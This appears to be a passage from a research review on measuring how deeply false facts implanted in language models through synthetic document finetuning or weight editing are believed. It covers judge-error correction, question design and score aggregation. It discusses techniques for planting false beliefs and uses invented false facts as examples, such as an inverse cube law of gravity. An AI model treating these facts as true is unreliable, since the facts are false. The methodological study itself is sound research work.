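One score falls and the other rises because the judge's main error differs between the two cases. In the first case, about 13 of every 100 answers really side with the implanted fact, and the judge correctly identifies 12 of them. It also wrongly counts 13 of the other 87 as beliefs, so more than half of the beliefs it reports are false positives. In the second case, most answers side with the fact, so few can be wrongly counted as beliefs, and the main error is missing about 9 real ones. This judge's errors cancel out at a true rate of 0.60. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that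 imperfect judges in general tend to overstate low rates and understate high ones.

Our hypothetical judge would give an unmodified baseline model a score of 0.15 even if the model never sided with the implanted fact. It would also shrink the gap between models, because observed scores of 0.25 and 0.80 differ by 0.55, while the corrected scores differ by 0.73. An uncorrected comparison therefore understates the effect of SDF if the judge makes the same errors on both models.

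The formula is valid only if every answer stays in the denominator. If researchers drop ambiguous answers, the judge's mistakes also change the denominator, and the researchers need a version of the formula with three categories.

### How many human labels it takes

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the observed rate is 0.3. Getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

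The same approach gives an interval for the corrected rate of 0.13 in the earlier illustration. If the researchers had estimated the judge's error rates from 200 human-labelled answers, half of which sided with the implanted fact, and then used the judge to grade 400 new answers, the interval would be roughly 0.03 to 0.23. Most of the uncertainty would come from the estimate of specificity, because at such a low rate nearly all the answers are ones the judge should reject. When the rate is high, the estimate of sensitivity matters more. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten answers of each kind, to decide which kind needs more labels.

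With too few labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main results.

It also shows why researchers should report the two kinds of error separately. Its judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points despite 24 mistakes. The same judge could be much further off on a set of answers with a different balance of positives and negatives.

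### When the judge makes different errors on different models

A single measurement of the judge's accuracy can be used to correct the results for every model only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists the assumption of equal accuracy as a limitation even for its single task, where it applied error rates from 164 pairs to a set of 65,704.

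In belief tests, the judge's accuracy is likely to differ depending on which type of model it is grading. A prompted model may copy phrases from its system prompt, which resembles the description given to the judge, so its answers are easy to match. An SDF model has no such text in its context and may add details that the judge was not given. An unmodified model often doesn't mention the subject.

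In an invented example, an SDF model and a prompted model each side with the implanted fact in half of their answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both. Its specificity is 0.95 on the prompted model but only 0.70 on the SDF model, where confident detail causes more false positives. The observed rates are therefore 0.475 for the prompted model and 0.60 for the SDF model. If the researchers correct both rates with the prompted model's error rates, they get 0.50 and 0.65, which makes the false difference slightly larger.

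In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a more extreme case in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, read two models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions with the final answers removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy.

On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, so Gemma led by 4.8 percentage points. But the judge marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct and only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using error rates measured on Qwen alone, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie.

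Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. The judge was too inaccurate for the formula to work well. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For Gemma's biology answers it was 0.09, which made any small error about eleven times larger.

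Biology was the worst of the four subjects, but the others had problems too. In mathematics, the judge's overall accuracy didn't differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3. In law, the raw scores were about 72% and 70%, while the true figures were 33% and 31%. The gap between the models was almost exactly right only because the judge overstated both scores by about 39 points.

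Fiedler's best results came from a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels. Suppose people label 100 of a model's answers and find that 40% agree with the implanted fact, while the judge's labels give 50% for the same answers and 55% for the model's full set. In its simplest form, the method adds the 5-point difference between the judge's two figures to the human figure and gets 45%. PPI++ gives that difference less weight when the judge is unreliable, so a bad judge distorts the estimate only a little. But it needs human labels for every model, and it didn't fully correct the biology comparison, where it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead instead of 4.8.

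### How large a difference could judge error explain?

Judged results still have some value. If two models have the same true belief rate, the judge can make them look different only to the extent that its error rates differ between them. A false gap of 50 points would require the judge's sensitivity or specificity to differ by at least 50 points between the models. Across the four subjects and two judges that Fiedler tested, the largest such difference was about 24 points.

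Belief tests may be harder for judges than exam questions, so that figure is only a guide, but it still helps separate strong results from weak ones. In Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, the original model and the prompt-conditioned one differed by about 46 points, and judge error is unlikely to explain all of that. A further stage of training added 8 points, which a fairly small change in the judge's accuracy could explain.

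### Checking a judge in practice

Researchers can grade every answer twice, once with the false world described first and once with it described second. The verdict should not depend on the order. Randomising the order, as Jose and Stastny do, protects the average from order effects, but grading both ways also shows how often the two verdicts differ. Repeating some gradings in the same order would show how much of that difference is ordinary randomness.

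Researchers shouldn't tell the judge which model wrote an answer or, where possible, which description is false. The causal test seems to require the judge to know which is false, because an answer with details from neither description counts as true, but researchers could separate labeling from scoring. The judge would report only whether an answer contains details from description A, description B, both or neither, and a program given the false description's label would compute the score. The same labels could produce both a causal-style score and a Fermi-style score, which would show how much the rule for "neither" answers matters.

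**A second judge from another model family is a useful check.** If the two judges disagree mostly about one model's answers, their error rates probably differ between the models being graded, and a comparison based on either judge is doubtful. Agreement is weaker evidence that the grades are reliable, because both judges may accept the same confidently stated falsehood.

**Researchers should collect human labels for each model and each test.** Labels for Open-Ended answers don't show how accurate the judge is on downstream tasks, where it has different instructions. The sample should be random and include answers that the judge rejected. Checking only the accepted answers shows how many of the reported beliefs are real, but not how many the judge missed. With 200 labels per model per test, three models and five tests would require 3,000 labels. Researchers with less time could start with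 the comparisons their conclusions depend on.

Human labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing. At least two people should label some of the same answers separately, because Lee and colleagues' correction treats human labels as the truth. If people can't agree on whether an answer about oven maintenance shows a belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the question or the grading instructions need rewriting before the judge is compared with human labels.

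## Why do scores on single direct questions mislead?

Even if a judge grades every answer correctly, the score depends on what the researchers ask. The easiest questions to write are direct ones, such as how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. A model can learn to answer 450°F while the rest of its knowledge about baking stays the same. Asking more direct questions doesn't help much, because forty versions of the oven question all test the same link between cakes and 450°F. The number of versions is also limited. In the honey experiments described earlier, language models struggled to write even 50 different open questions about one fact.

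### Direct recall in knowledge editing

The habit of testing with direct questions comes from knowledge editing, an older line of research on changing single facts in a model without retraining all of it. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "Inter Miami". An edit replaces the object, so the obvious test is to give the model the subject and relation and see whether it produces the new object.

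*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the three measures that researchers originally used. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to the question used in the edit. Generalizability measures whether it gives that answer when the question is reworded. Locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Generalizability is much narrower than what Slocum and colleagues call generality. A reworded question is still a direct question, so a model can score 100% on generalizability without ever using the fact in its reasoning.

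Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that this was not enough. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, that person's siblings should usually change too. They called such changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, with six tests for them. The table below illustrates the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The scores come from *SUIT* (2025). They are for AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, on 100 edits about popular subjects.

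| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 0.210 |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 0.482 |
| Descriptions that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 0.000 |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has a sibling called Carminowe | 1.000 |
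| Other correct answers that should remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 1.000 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same person as before | 0.597 |

The edited model always applied the new fact when a question used another name for the subject, but it got only about a fifth of the logical consequences right. AlphaEdit's score of zero may be due more to the test setup than to the method. The other two methods in the same comparison also scored zero, whereas the methods that Cohen and colleagues tried on GPT-2 averaged between 14% and 39% on this test.

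Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows how little a direct question can reveal. They tested only edits for which the model gave the new answer when asked directly, so every edit had a perfect direct score. They also dropped any test question that the model had got wrong before the edit. Even so, average accuracy on the six tests was only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the editing method. The largest model they edited had 20 billion parameters and all the models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

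Edited models did worst on questions about an edit's logical consequences when its subject was well known. After edits with ROME, an early weight-editing method, GPT-J answered 53.8% of these questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a popular subject has more related facts to update. The same could apply to egregious implanted facts, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

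But a wrong answer about a consequence doesn't mean that the old belief survived. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 wrong answers from LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, after edits with ROME. Only 20.5% were the original answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in the other 34.5% it named something else or produced unrelated text. A score that only compares the implanted fact with the truth would miss cases where the edit damaged the old knowledge without putting anything coherent in its place.

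The best scores on RippleEdits came from putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights. Cohen and colleagues introduced the fact with the words "Imagine that", and LLaMA scored on average 29 percentage points higher than its ROME-edited version. Questions about consequences can therefore expose a shallow weight edit, but a model that has only been told to imagine the fact can also pass them, just as prompted models passed Slocum and colleagues' generality tests.

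### How current editing papers measure success

The older measures remained in use after RippleEdits. *LOKI* (2026) still describes reliability, generalization to rephrasings and locality as the three standard metrics. Many papers also use a more lenient scoring method than asking the model a question and reading its answer.

One lenient method is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of the correct answer after being shown all the words before it. *KLOD* (2026) uses this method and measures the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Suppose, for example, that the implanted answer is "four hundred and fifty degrees" and the model still believes in 350°F. It wrongly predicts "three" as the first word. The evaluator then supplies "four", and the model correctly predicts "hundred", "and", "fifty" and "degrees". If each word is one token, the model scores 80% for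 a fact that it hasn't learned.

Other papers compare probabilities. *HiEdit* (2026) counts an edit on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes this kind of comparison as widely used. A model could pass by giving 450°F a 2% probability and 350°F a 1% probability, even if it would reply that the temperature depends on the cake.

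Some researchers have responded with stricter tests. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* adds questions in the style of fact-checking and, for some experiments, counts only exact matches. *AnyEdit* (2025) calls the standard metrics insufficient for knowledge that takes a long passage to express. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that teacher forcing overestimates how usable an edit is, and adds questions that take several steps of reasoning. It also adds multiple-choice questions whose options are the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". The "uncertain" option is useful because a two-option question such as MCQ Distinguish forces a model to choose even when it has no settled view.

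### Direct scores level off early

The direct tests in belief research are better than tests that supply the first word of the answer. In Open-Ended Belief, for example, the model writes the whole answer itself. But Slocum and colleagues found that scores on direct questions stop rising while the implanted belief is still getting deeper.

The clearest evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which more varied documents greatly improved indirect reasoning but hardly changed the scores on direct questions. In the least varied set, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the universe context. A researcher who asked only direct questions would have judged these paraphrases about as good as the full set of news articles, textbooks and papers.

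Slocum and colleagues explain this by arguing that diverse documents force the model to connect the fact with what it already knows. Alternatively, a more varied corpus may simply cover more situations. If one document discusses the wear on bakery ovens at 450°F, a test question about maintenance budgets requires less reasoning than it seems to. Removing training documents that resemble the test questions would help separate these explanations. Either way, the direct questions missed a large difference between the models.

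Training on direct answers has a similar limit. When Sutradhar and Roger added more short question-and-answer pairs whose answers followed the false fact in the prompt to their training mix, the belief rate did not rise. Their explanation is that the pairs contained no reasoning, so the model didn't learn to use the facts in downstream tasks.

The number of documents matters in the same way as their variety. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. By 10,000, the models scored high on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish for subtle and BKC facts. Scores on Context Comparison, and on egregious facts generally, kept rising up to 40,000. At the paper's price of about $80 for 40,000 documents, someone who tested a plausible implanted fact only with direct questions would probably stop at 10,000 documents, or about $20, and miss the gains that another $60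 could bring. With only four corpus sizes, the experiment can't show exactly where each score levels off.

Sutradhar and Roger report a similar plateau. They trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and then put unfamiliar facts in its tag. The model acted on those facts in 44% of answers after training on one document per fact, 56% after 100 and 57% after 500. They concluded that more than about 100 documents per fact didn't help. They don't specify which questions they used in this experiment. If these were the simple questions from the main scaling experiment, extra documents might still have improved the model's performance on harder tests.

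Direct scores can also hide the effect of model size. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in models from several families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On the direct questions in Open-Ended Belief, scores were fairly flat across sizes because even the smaller models were close to the maximum. But larger models sided with the implanted facts more often on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison.

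### What each format asks of the model

In the main comparison, Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish gave similar results. Context Comparison was harder, and neither prompting nor SDF scored well on it for egregious facts.

It isn't obvious why, because MCQ Distinguish also shows the model the true answer. Context Comparison differs in the length of the accounts, and it also prompts the model to reason.

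Extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gap. Slocum and colleagues had an SDF version of Qwen3-32B think for longer about Context Comparison questions, and this did little to weaken its belief. The gap more likely comes from the content of the two accounts. A multiple-choice item may concern a single detail, such as how fast honeybees fly when defending their colony. The full universe context for that fact also says that some bees break the sound barrier. A model that accepts a speed of 80 mph when it sees only that number may well reject the full context.

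But a low score on Context Comparison isn't always a sign of doubt. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents in layman's language, scores fell on some tests, especially this one. They point out that the universe contexts contain highly technical language, which a model trained on the simpler documents would not have seen used for the implanted fact. The score may therefore depend partly on how closely the test matches the training documents in style. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so it is unclear why scores fell.

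The honey experiments led to a slightly different ranking of the formats, based on how well each had separated SDF models from unmodified and prompted ones in Wang and colleagues' results. Open-Ended Belief and Context Comparison looked most useful because they had the largest gaps. MCQ Distinguish was borderline, and MCQ Knowledge, which never offers the true answer, barely separated SDF models from prompted ones. This ranking favours open questions more than Slocum and colleagues' results do, but only for distinguishing between kinds of model. It doesn't mean that open questions can measure further improvement once an SDF model scores close to 100%. How well they separate models also depends on the prompt, since a model told to pretend passes them easily, and on whether answers that mention the prompt count as belief.

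Still, high direct scores reflect more than a learned habit of giving the false answer whenever a question contains the right keywords. Slocum and colleagues tested SDF models for this habit by surrounding the questions with two to ten distracting clauses, which can undo shallow fine-tuning. The models gave answers that matched the implanted facts as often as before.

### Using a law and rejecting it

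The false law of gravity shows how two reasonable tests can give opposite results for the same model. Under the real law, the force between two objects is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The implanted version replaces r² with r³. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the force to a quarter under the real law, but to an eighth under the implanted one.

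Slocum and colleagues found that the SDF model used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems. To take an invented example, it would answer "an eighth" to a question about doubling the distance, and the judge would count this as siding with the implanted fact. The belief also spread beyond direct questions and affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, which is several steps removed from the formula.

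But in the critique test, the gravity model could identify the inverse cube law as false. Its weights were the same in both tests, so it must have kept enough knowledge of the real law to recognise the error, even though it didn't use that knowledge in its calculations.

Slocum and colleagues did give the model a hint in the critique prompt by telling it that something was wrong. In one version, they also told it that it had written the text itself, and in another that a different model had. The second version sometimes made models moderately better at finding the error. But the hint can't fully explain why models succeed, because SDF models with more plausible implanted facts got the same hint and usually missed the error.

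A more likely explanation is that the model has learned both laws and the question determines which one it uses. To solve a physics problem, the model needs a formula, and thousands of training documents have supplied one. When asked to find a mistake, it has to draw on everything else it knows about gravity to make a comparison. The reasoning that Slocum and colleagues examined in their Qwen3-32B models fits this explanation. The models switched between the false account and the true one in at most 10% of cases, and usually ended with whichever they had started with. If the gravity model behaves in the same way, the opening of a question could largely determine the result.

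The paper refers readers to an appendix for transcripts of this behaviour, but the transcripts there are about the Kansas abortion vote. Readers therefore can't check how confidently the gravity model rejected the cube law, or whether it returned to that law when the researchers repeated the original question at the end of the critique test.

This conflict appeared only when a question gave the model a reason to doubt the law. Adding indirect questions wouldn't have revealed it, since the model's estimates about planets also followed the false law. The physics problems might be the right test for a model that only has to do calculations in an imaginary universe, but the critique is a much closer match for an agent that will read other people's work and look for errors.

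### Installing one part of a story

AlphaEdit can make a direct question misleading in another way, because it may install only part of an implanted fact. The method searches for the layer that holds the existing fact, then changes a weight matrix there so that the model's activations for the subject lead to the new object. To protect other knowledge, it allows only changes that don't affect a reference set of activations, which Slocum and colleagues collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

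AlphaEdit suits simple replacements, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome. A universe context contains many connected claims, so Slocum and colleagues broke each one into single sentences and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite them as replacements. Short sentences lost their context. For instance, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. In longer sentences with a long introduction, the edit attaches the new object to the introduction as well as the subject, because AlphaEdit represents the subject by the activations at its last token, which also reflect all the words before it.

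"Believe It or Not" reports that AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Writing many more replacements for each claim didn't reliably help. For example, an edited model might recommend baking cakes at 450°F but still call for room-temperature butter and a teaspoon of vanilla. It would get full marks if tested only on the oven temperature and none if tested only on the butter.

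The published answers don't include an example of such a partial success. In one, the edited model discusses whether finance students should study psychology and never mentions the Fibonacci research. In another, after a warning that it has learned something false, it correctly says that Kansas voters defeated the amendment. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for isolated facts rather than whole stories. But it shows why a direct question about one detail can't measure whether a model believes the whole story.

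### When the change stays close to the question

SDF can fall short in a similar way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions about these subjects, but it did not change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in downstream tasks.

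This seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues, whose SDF models used most kinds of implanted fact in downstream tasks. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Slocum and colleagues wrote each task to make a particular fact relevant, and the judge looked for details of that fact. The ICML study measured sentiment, which is less closely tied to any single claim. A model could learn that doctors often order unnecessary scans, and so sound more critical of medicine, but have no reason to write a hospital's appointment software differently.

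The same study also trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. The effect was weaker on questions further from politics, but it still influenced a downstream task on gender bias. The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs presented in documents. However, the two experiments also differed in subject matter and format (conversations versus documents), and either difference could have contributed to the result.

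*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes and found a similar pattern inside the 8B model. After training on a false fact, the model's representations of related claims did not always change strongly, while those of unrelated control claims stayed largely stable. A direct question about the implanted fact would not have shown how far the change had spread.

### The case for direct questions

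Direct questions are still reasonable to use because they take little compute, and multiple-choice answers don't need a judge. Sutradhar and Roger used simple questions to track their method across nine training sets, ranging from 100 to 10,000 facts, and tested each model on 100 unfamiliar facts. Their fuller evaluation used only 25 facts but needed 22 questions per fact for the generality tests alone. Running it on every model would have taken much more compute and might not have changed the overall trend.

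Scores on direct questions also change early in training, when harder tests may show little. If a model trained on 2,000 documents still recommends 350°F, there is little point in debating it for four turns. Low direct scores can help explain a failure on another test, as they did for the SDF model in the bleach experiment.

Direct questions also usually have a clear correct answer, whereas the consequences of a false fact are often unclear. If Messi changes teams, for example, he may or may not move to another country. Under an inverse cube law, a planet pushed slightly out of a circular orbit would spiral towards its star or drift away from it, so it is hard to say how a model that believes the law should answer a question about the length of a year. A universe context can settle some of these questions in advance, but not all. When a model fails a test of consequences, the researchers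 may have expected a different consequence from the one the model inferred.

For some uses, a direct answer is enough. Suppose a company changes its telephone number and edits its chatbot to match. The edit succeeds if customers who ask for the number get the new one, whether or not the chatbot would defend it in a debate.

Direct questions may not be enough to test a model whose dangerous knowledge has been replaced with harmless errors. A malicious user would probably begin by asking for the information directly, but could also paste the model's false instructions into a new conversation and ask what was wrong with them. A model that behaved like the one trained on the inverse cube law might then correct them.

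## How should unclear answers be counted and separate scores combined?

A thorough belief test uses several kinds of question and produces hundreds of labelled answers per model. To turn these into a score, researchers must decide how to count answers that take no side, what to compare the result with, and whether to combine the tests into one number. Two teams that decide differently could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

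### Answers that take no side

Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers, while Sutradhar and Roger keep every answer in the denominator. Sutradhar and Roger's downstream test asks 8 questions about each of 25 facts, so the denominator is 200 for every model, even when some answers are unclear.

Suppose 30 of 100 answers support the implanted fact, 10 support the truth and 60 are unclear. Dropping the unclear answers gives a rate of 75%, which assumes they would have split three to one, like the clear ones. Keeping them in the total gives 30%, which assumes none of them reflects belief. Without either assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

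The choice can also change which model comes out ahead, as in this invented comparison:

| Model | Implanted fact | Truth | Unclear | Rate without unclear answers | Rate with all answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% | 30% | 30–90% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% | 50% | 50–70% |

The ranges overlap, so these labels can't settle which model believes the fact more often.

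Dropping unclear answers is especially risky in robustness tests, because a model may back down by becoming vague. In the Kansas debate described earlier, the prompted model backed down without saying that the amendment had failed. If a judge labels such an ending ambiguous, the debate is left out of the score. A model that held firm in four debates, conceded one and wavered in five would then score 80%.

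*Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that could score all three labels. Researchers give each label a weight, and the method computes a weighted average with an uncertainty range. If the implanted fact gets 1 point, the truth 0 and an unclear answer half a point, model A scores about 60%. But the half point treats a lack of evidence as half a belief. Publishing the counts for all three labels is simpler and lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

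Sutradhar and Roger also avoid using only the answers that act on the fact as the denominator. In their experiment with 40 training facts, belief without citing rose from 21% of all answers with one document per fact to 28% with 100. As a share of the answers that acted on the fact, it barely rose, from 48% to 50%. The model acted on the fact more often, but when it did, it was about as likely as before to name the prompt.

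### Generic answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Four endorse the implanted fact, and six are generic, mentioning neither the implanted version nor the true one. Slocum and colleagues' causal instructions generally count generic answers as supporting the true version, so the score is 40%. Their Fermi instructions treat generic answers as ambiguous, which excludes them from the calculation and raises the score to 100%.

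With every answer in the denominator, the score is 40% under both sets of instructions. That is a good reason to prefer Sutradhar and Roger's rule, but the rule can understate belief. If only half the questions give a model any reason to bring up the fact, even a model that fully believes it may score no more than 50%. A true-fact control would reveal this, because its score would be low too.

### Refusals

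Refusals cause a similar problem with AKC facts. On Open-Ended Belief, Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned model declined to answer 20% of the time, with the explanation that the event was after its knowledge cutoff, while the baseline model declined 50% of the time. The paper scores each model only on the questions it answered.

Suppose that the fine-tuned model answers 80 of 100 questions and the baseline answers 50, and that 80% of each model's answers support the false version. The published scores would be tied at 80%. As a share of all 100 questions, the rates would be 64% for the fine-tuned model and 40% for the baseline, only because the fine-tuned model answered more questions.

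The drop in refusals may be a sign that SDF worked, since a model that has learned about an event is less likely to say it doesn't know about it. But the training may also have made the model more likely to answer questions about recent events in general. Researchers could check by asking about other events after the cutoff that the documents never mention. If the model refuses less often there too, the drop isn't specific to the implanted fact.

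The two models may also have answered different questions. The baseline might answer only when the wording contains a clue, which could raise or lower its score. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered and report the refusal rates alongside. With refusal rates of 20% and 50%, this shared set would contain between 30% and 50% of the questions, so researchers would need to write more questions.

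### Adjusting for the floor and the ceiling

Once the denominator is settled, a score still needs reference points. The unmodified model provides a floor, and a true-fact control provides a ceiling. We can combine them into a baseline-adjusted score:

adjusted score = (s − b) / (c − b)

Here *s* is the trained model's implanted belief rate, *b* is the unmodified model's rate on the same questions, and *c* is the rate at which a model trained on a true fact sides with that fact. A score of 0 means that training changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that the false fact did as well as the true one. These examples are invented:

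| Implanted fact | Unmodified model (b) | Trained model (s) | True-fact control (c) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Plausible | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Very plausible | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The implausible fact has the lowest raw score after training but the highest adjusted score, because its score rose by the largest share of its possible increase.

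The adjustment also cancels some judge error. The judge from the earlier illustration, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, would turn the first row's rates of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90 into 0.30, 0.675 and 0.825. The adjusted score is still 0.71, because the judge's errors scale and shift all three rates by the same amounts. The errors cancel only if the judge makes the same errors on all three models and every answer stays in the denominator.

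The formula becomes unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. In the last row, they are 0.05 apart. If each rate comes from 40 questions, one more answer matching the implanted fact would raise the adjusted score from 0.50 to 1, and one fewer would lower it to 0. AKC facts are the most likely to have this problem, because the unmodified model already answers as if many of them were true. If the floor equals the ceiling, the score is undefined, and if the floor is higher, the score has the wrong sign.

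One unstable fact can also distort an average. The mean of the first and last adjusted scores is 0.61, but it would fall to 0.36 if the very plausible fact lost one answer. Averaging *s*, *b* and *c* across the two facts before applying the formula gives 0.70, which would fall only to 0.67 after the same loss. This second method is steadier, but it gives more weight to facts with more room to change.

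The adjustment also assumes that the true and false facts are matched for plausibility. Neither of the two main studies has a behavioural true-fact control, so nobody can calculate this score from their results. For now, *s* − *b* is a reasonable substitute, as long as the raw rates appear next to it.

### Combining several tests

Suppose that one model scores 0.9 on direct questions, 0.1 on critique and 0.8 on Fermi estimates, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The rule for combining them determines whether they look the same:

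| Rule | Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 | Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| At least 0.5 on every test | Fails | Passes |
| At least 0.7 on every test | Fails | Fails |

A mean lets a strong result make up for a weak one. That makes sense when the tests measure the same thing, but critique and direct recall don't. The first model would be a poor choice for an agent that reviews other people's work, however well it recites the fact. A mean also depends on how many tests of each kind researchers include. If they add two more formats of direct question, recall counts three times as much as critique.

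The minimum avoids this, but random error lowers it. If a model's true rate is 0.6 on each of three tests, with 40 independent answers per test, the lowest observed score will average about 0.53. With ten tests it will average about 0.48, so a study with more tests will tend to report a lower minimum for the same model. The minimum also tends to come from the test with the lowest ceiling, which is a reason to adjust scores for the ceiling first.

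A researcher who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any model pass or fail. The pass mark should follow from the intended use. In the honeypot experiment described earlier, for example, a shallow belief was enough, so a low score on Context Comparison didn't matter.

Researchers can also report the share of facts that pass every test. This share can't be calculated from the average for each test alone. If 60% of facts pass each of three tests, between 0% and 60% of the facts could pass all three, so researchers need to record which tests each fact failed.

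Slocum and colleagues treat generality, robustness and internal representation separately and never calculate a single belief-depth score. However, in one experiment on salience, they combine three question formats (Open-Ended Belief, MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison) to get a measure of overall belief that they could compare with changes in activations. None of these formats tests indirect reasoning, so the combined score contains no evidence about generality. It can also hide which format changed. If Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish stayed at 0.9 while Context Comparison fell from 0.8 to 0.2, a simple mean would drop from 0.87 to 0.67, which would look like a moderate weakening in all three formats.

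Their standard truth probe already combines two results, since it counts a success only when it classifies the false statement as true and the true one as false. If each happened 80% of the time, the combined rate could be from 60% to 80%. Guessing independently on both statements would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a two-option question. Averaging a probe score with an MCQ Distinguish score would therefore mix scales with different chance levels.

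Sutradhar and Roger also report their tests separately, but one of them, adversarial robustness, contains two different kinds of question. The false claim in one example is that Canada's capital is New York City and that the city is in the Himalayas. In one question, the user cites official sources that name Ottawa as the capital and asks the model to reconcile the accounts. In another, the user says New York is on the Atlantic coast and asks for the best ferry routes. To show belief on the ferry question, the model has to correct the user without being asked, and a model that believes the claim might go along with the user instead. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether a low result came from giving up the claim or from failing to object.

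### What a push-back score mixes together

In Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, an attempt counts as a success only if the model asserts the fact in its first answer and still asserts it after both rebuttals. The score is the share of all 200 attempts, eight for each of 25 facts, that succeed. The paper's main text describes the measure more loosely, as the share of conversations in which the model still asserts the fact at the end.

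The stricter rule ensures that every success starts with an assertion of the fact, but it combines two quantities:

push-back score = initial belief rate × persistence

Persistence is the share of conversations in which the model never backs down, counting only those that began with it asserting the fact. If the score instead counted all conversations, a model that asserts the fact in half of them and never backs down would score 50%, and so would a model that asserts it every time but backs down in half. The first model may need better training documents, while the second has a belief that often gives way under pressure.

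This affects how we read the earlier scores, 0.6% for the original model and 47% for the prompt-conditioned one. They come from 320 conversations, four for each of 80 facts. Further reinforcement learning (RL) raised the prompt-conditioned model's score to 55%. The paper doesn't give the initial rates for these conversations. The original model might have rejected nearly every fact at the start, in which case its score is weak evidence about its persistence.

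The same goes for the gain from RL. If, hypothetically, the prompt-conditioned model had asserted the fact at first in 60% of conversations and the RL model in 70%, persistence would be about 78% and 79%. RL would then have made the model more likely to assert the fact at first, but no harder to argue out of it.

Publishing the initial rate and persistence separately would resolve this, but selection can still bias the persistence score. A model that accepts only the most plausible facts may persist more often because those facts are easier to defend. Comparing persistence only on facts that both models asserted at the start is fairer.

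### Many answers, few facts

A model's answers to forty questions about one fact are correlated. If training fails to implant the fact, the model will probably answer most of the questions truthfully. Treating each answer as independent therefore makes a score look more precise than it is.

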